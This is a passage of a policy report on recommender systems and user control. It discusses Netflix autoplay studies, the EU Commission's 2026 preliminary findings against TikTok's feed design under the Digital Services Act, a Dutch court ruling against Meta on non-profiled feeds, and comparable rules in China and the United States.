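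Thirteen of the 20 Netflix interviewees also used the service to manage their mood. One wanted to "turn off my brain for a little bit", and choosing among thousands of titles would defeat the purpose. Such people have decided not to choose for themselves, which Sunstein considers a use of freedom. The view that prediction simply takes something from users does not describe their experience.

But a person who lets the service choose at eight o'clock may want to choose for herself at eleven. To do that, she has to notice that she wants to, know that she can, and manage it while tired and in the middle of a series. Only four of the 20 interviewees had ever turned autoplay off. Some of the others wanted to but hadn't known it was possible until the interviewer mentioned it, and one promised to change the setting that night. At the time, members had to open Netflix in a web browser to find the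 setting. A viewing record looks the same whether someone can't find it or is happy to let the next episode play.

People often took back control when it was easy. Participants in the SwitchTube test changed modes a median of 8.5 times in the week. Some of this was curiosity in the first few minutes, but people also settled into a pattern the researchers hadn't expected. They searched for what they wanted, watched it, and then turned recommendations on to see where they led. All the participants had wanted to change their habits before they joined, so other people might use such a switch less.

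Schaffner and colleagues suggest that a service should return control at the end of a session, or from time to time during it, even to people who gave it up willingly. That could help someone choose what to watch that night, but it would do less for someone whose tastes or subscriptions had changed while the service was in control. In the experiment on X, for example, people who turned off the ranked feed kept following the activists they had found through it.

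A survey about comfort with personalised selection would need to cover more than whether people like having a service choose for them. Researchers could also ask when people last wanted to choose for themselves, what they did about it, and whether it worked. Someone who is comfortable and has never tried to take back control can report only on their comfort, not on whether the controls work.

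## What regulators and courts have found

Users can report that a "Not interested" button seems to do nothing, but they cannot see how much weight the software gives it. Regulators can demand a company's internal documents, and courts can order it to change its product. In 2026 the European Commission, which enforces EU rules on the largest platforms, challenged the design of TikTok's main feed, "For You". Its findings are still preliminary, and most of the rules they are based on do not apply to services like Netflix.

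### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places some duties on online platforms in general and stricter ones on the largest.

| Article | What the company must do | Who must do it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Avoid interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair free and informed decisions | Online platforms, except small companies |
| 27 | State the main criteria behind recommendations and why some count for more than others. If there are several ways of ranking, let users switch at any time from the place where the ranking appears | Online platforms, except small companies |
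| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling | The largest platforms and search engines |
| 34 | Assess serious risks at least once a year, including risks from the design of recommenders | The largest platforms and search engines |
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | The largest platforms and search engines |

The largest platforms are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. TikTok has 170 million, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026).

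Under Article 27, a platform must explain its ranking in words but need not publish the weights. A user might learn that shares count for more than likes but not how much more, even though that difference can determine which of two clips appears first.

Article 38 does not guarantee variety. A list of the most popular videos would satisfy it, and when Netflix's researchers simulated a page of popular titles, members' plays became much more concentrated on a few titles.

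Articles 34 and 35 regulate more of a platform's design. The University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) explains that the largest platforms must look for risks in how their services work, including risks to public health and to minors, as well as remove illegal content. The Commission therefore has to show that a company assessed a risk badly or did too little about it, but not that a recommendation harmed any particular person. This makes the rules easier to enforce, but a breach is weaker evidence of harm than a successful claim for damages would be.

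### Why Netflix mostly falls outside these rules

The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information at its users' request and spreads it to the public. Netflix selects its own catalogue, so its film and television service does not fit the definition. Spotify licenses most of its music from record companies, but podcasters upload shows and listeners publish playlists, so Articles 25 and 27 may apply to parts of the service. The Commission does not appear to have designated either service as one of the largest platforms.

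Joan, the viewer who played a thriller instead of her documentary, therefore has no right under Article 38 to a home page without profiling on a film service, though she would on YouTube or TikTok. Data protection law applies to Netflix and lets people object to profiling in some circumstances, but it contains no express right to an unpersonalised home page.

### February: endless scrolling

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the Digital Services Act. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok constantly "rewards" people with new videos, which feeds the urge to keep scrolling and shifts their brains into "autopilot mode". The Commission cited research suggesting that this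 can lead to compulsive behaviour and weaken self-control.

Investigators examined TikTok's risk reports, internal data and answers to their questions, reviewed published research, and interviewed experts, including some on behavioural addiction. They concluded that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. They also thought the screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss and the parental controls demanded too much time and skill from parents.

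The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll "over time", introduce effective breaks, including at night, and change its recommender. TikTok called the Commission's findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them by every available means, the German broadcaster DW reported.

The Commission's complaint is that TikTok did not investigate late-night use as a possible sign of compulsion. Such use is a good reason to investigate, though it does not prove compulsion, since some people work night shifts. The finding is less informative about prediction, because the Commission criticised the features as a package, and an endless feed of videos chosen only for their popularity would also play the next one automatically.

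### July: the accounts of minors

The July finding mainly concerns who can see minors' posts, not what the feed shows minors. If a minor makes an account public, people without a TikTok account may be able to watch that minor's videos. TikTok may also recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any other user, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026).

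Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, explains in *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) that strangers can also find private accounts through other users' follower lists, and that anyone can see their profile photos. The Commission fears this could lead to unwanted contact and cyberbullying. Its published evidence mostly describes how the settings work, so outsiders can check much of it.

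The Commission wants videos on minors' accounts, even "public" ones, to be visible by default only to people the minor has accepted. Older minors could widen that audience, but only within TikTok. The Commission also wants TikTok to stop recommending minors' videos to other users. TikTok said it would review the findings and "continue to engage constructively" (McNeil, 2026, *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book*).

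In this case, the Commission held a company responsible for a default that users could change. Critics of autoplay want companies held responsible for such defaults too. The case adds little evidence on whether prediction narrows choice.

### November: the "rabbit hole"

In a preliminary finding on 6 November 2026, the European Commission challenged TikTok's recommender. When a user interacts more with one kind of video, TikTok recommends more videos like it, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults.

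EU investigators obtained internal documents and data, and studied roughly 20,000 videos with advice from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. Officials told Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, that the investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. One video about what someone eats in a day may be harmless, but officials argued that hundreds in a row could damage a viewer's wellbeing.

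The European Commission also preliminarily found that TikTok's options for changing recommendations do not work, because refreshing the feed helps only briefly and "not interested" stops working after a while. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that the algorithm gives viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something.

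Suppose, for example, that the software gives a video 4 points for each minute it expects the user to watch, and subtracts 1 point if she has rejected similar videos. A dieting video it expects her to watch for 0.8 minutes scores (4 × 0.8) − 1 = 2.2. A cookery video it expects her to watch for 0.4 minutes scores 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. The software ranks the dieting video first, even though she has asked for fewer like it.

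The Commission suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time to choose videos and rely more on what users explicitly say they want. It also wants controls that are easier to find and use, and regular tests of the algorithm. In the example, the user's request would then decide the order. But TikTok would know little about people who never state their preferences. They might get a blander feed or have to do more work to get a good one.

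TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gave users "direct and intuitive control". In Kaplan and colleagues' tests, unwanted topics often returned once the accounts stopped rejecting them, which supports the Commission on one point.

It is harder to judge how often real users end up in long runs of harmful videos. Officials kept their specific testing methods secret so that platforms could not prepare for them, which also stops outsiders from repeating the tests. Histories that TikTok users donated to researchers suggested that much of the feed did not follow from their known interests. That does not contradict the Commission, because a feed that is varied for most people can still be dangerously repetitive for a few.

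### How TikTok rated its own risk

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) cites TikTok's 2025 risk report to the EU as evidence that the company had already identified the problem, which it calls "Concentrated Content". In the report, TikTok acknowledged that recommendations could narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing could harm them even if each video followed the company's rules.

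TikTok assessed the risk from its recommender within a broad category that also included extended use and social comparison. It rated the category's overall risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. A reader cannot tell how much of either rating is due to the recommender.

The evidence for the lower rating also does not match the safeguard. TikTok's main measure, "dispersion", is meant to avoid showing a series of similar videos that are each acceptable on their own. As evidence, TikTok reported how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that removals do not measure whether someone is still being shown a fifth permitted video on the same theme. TikTok also did not disclose how much repetition it allows.

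TikTok may have better evidence internally. Chase Nasca died by suicide in February 2022, aged 16, after TikTok had shown him many videos about sadness and suicide. Martin describes a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which revealed that Nasca was in a control group of about 10 per cent of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. His case alone cannot show how the changes would have affected him, but a control group of that size should have let TikTok measure their average effect on users, which its public ratings do not include.

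### What has to happen before a decision

TikTok can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024. The German group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie notes in *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) that the Commission had still not issued a final decision against the company when it published its fifth set of preliminary findings in November 2026. The group adds that the Commission could order temporary measures if users were at risk of serious harm.

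Cases can also end without a ruling on the disputed design. In December 2025, the European Commission closed its case on TikTok's advertising transparency by accepting binding commitments. The consulting firm KPMG counted 15 investigations under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Three had ended, two with commitments and one with a fine. Also in December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it considered the site's blue tick deceptive under Article 25 of the DSA. The Commission has thus enforced Article 25 against a verification badge, but not against a recommendation feed.

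### A choice that has to last

Article 38 gives users of the largest platforms an alternative to profiling but does not specify how long their choice must last. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court over this in 2025. Facebook and Instagram had feeds without profiling, but users had to look for them, and the profiled feed returned when users reopened the apps.

On 2 October 2025 a judge in Amsterdam ruled for Bits of Freedom. He held that an option that does not persist conflicts with the DSA's aim of giving users real control over what they see. He ordered Meta to make the alternative easy to reach for Dutch users and to keep it on once they had chosen it, even after they closed the app. Meta had two weeks to comply or face a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The case was urgent partly because the Netherlands was about to hold a general election.

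Meta said it would appeal and argued that the European Commission and EU regulators, not national courts, should decide such questions. The judge's order was provisional because it was made in summary proceedings, so it did not settle the law for the whole EU.

Still, it is the clearest ruling on the kind of choice that concerns critics. The judge found it sufficient that people had to keep making a decision they had already made, and did not require proof that profiled feeds made anyone ill. Similarly, the EU's guidelines on protecting minors recommend that a user's feedback have a "lasting impact" on the feed, according to KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University.

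### How many people use the alternatives

Few public figures show how many people use feeds without profiling. Isola notes that TikTok, in its risk report, measures its user tools by how many people adopt them, not by their effects. In the experiment on X's feed, 24 per cent of participants had already been using the chronological version. The participants were paid American volunteers, so the share among Europeans on TikTok or Instagram could be very different.

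Even an accurate count would be hard to interpret if the app returned to the profiled feed each time someone opened it. Suppose 100 people all prefer a feed without profiling, and each opens the app ten times a day but bothers to switch only twice. The company would record use of the profiled feed on 80 per cent of visits, although nobody preferred it. If the setting persisted, that figure would fall to zero once everyone had switched.

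A company could find out which feed people want by asking a random sample to choose between the two when they first open the app, with neither preselected. It could keep that choice in place and ask again a month later. If few people chose the unprofiled feed, that would be good evidence that most prefer personalisation, provided the unprofiled feed was not deliberately poor.

### Rules in China and the United States

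China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. Services must either offer an option that does not target users' personal characteristics or provide a convenient way to switch off recommendations. If a user switches them off, the service must stop making them immediately. Users can also select or delete the personal labels the software uses. Djeffal, Hitrova and Magrani, in *Recommender Systems and Autonomy*, describe the rules as a push for more user control and transparency.

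On paper, these rights are broader than those under Article 38 because they apply whatever a service's size and whether or not its users upload anything, so a Chinese film service has to comply too. Farah, who misread her feed, could delete a false label if the service displayed it. The breadth of these rights doesn't show whether many Chinese users exercise them.

American states have focused on children. New York and California passed laws in 2024 that require a parent's consent before a platform gives a minor an "addictive feed" (broadly, one that uses information about the user to select posts). Industry groups challenged California's law as a restriction on speech, but in September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block most of it.

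Both laws cover feeds of material that users create or share, so they don't apply to a Netflix home page. They also exempt the next item in an existing sequence from the same source, much like the next episode of a series. The legislators evidently worried more about software choosing what comes next than about users continuing something. YouTube users made a similar distinction when they complained about autoplay but not about their own playlists.

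In September 2026 the Commission proposed its own law for children, the KIDS Act. It would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement to decide what to recommend to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision.

### Legal harm and a narrow home page

Internal documents can reveal what a company knew, which bots and surveys cannot. Lawsuits can go further, because witnesses testify under oath and the other side can question them. But companies often settle before trial. TikTok settled in California with a 20-year-old who claimed to have become addicted to social media, so that case produced no verdict on whether TikTok's design had caused the harm.

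Investigators also find mainly what the law tells them to look for. The viewer who is shown only crime dramas is not ill, nobody has deceived her, and she can search for something else. Even if the DSA covered her service, a regulator would struggle to describe the lack of mountaineering films in her recommendations as a serious risk. The EU's AI Act applies more widely, but it bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

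EU law requires on-demand film services to make at least 30 per cent of their catalogues European and to give those works prominence. This can introduce viewers to works they would not have looked for. However, the rule's purpose is to support European culture and production, and a service could comply by promoting the same few European crime series to everyone.

The Commission planned to propose another law, the Digital Fairness Act, in the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act* lists addictive design and unfair personalisation among the law's expected subjects. Isola writes that it may require businesses to give consumers effective ways to switch off features such as autoplay. A rule for businesses in general could apply to Netflix, which already lets members turn autoplay off. How much the rule helped members would depend on whether it made the setting easier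 to find, since some of the interviewees had not known it existed.
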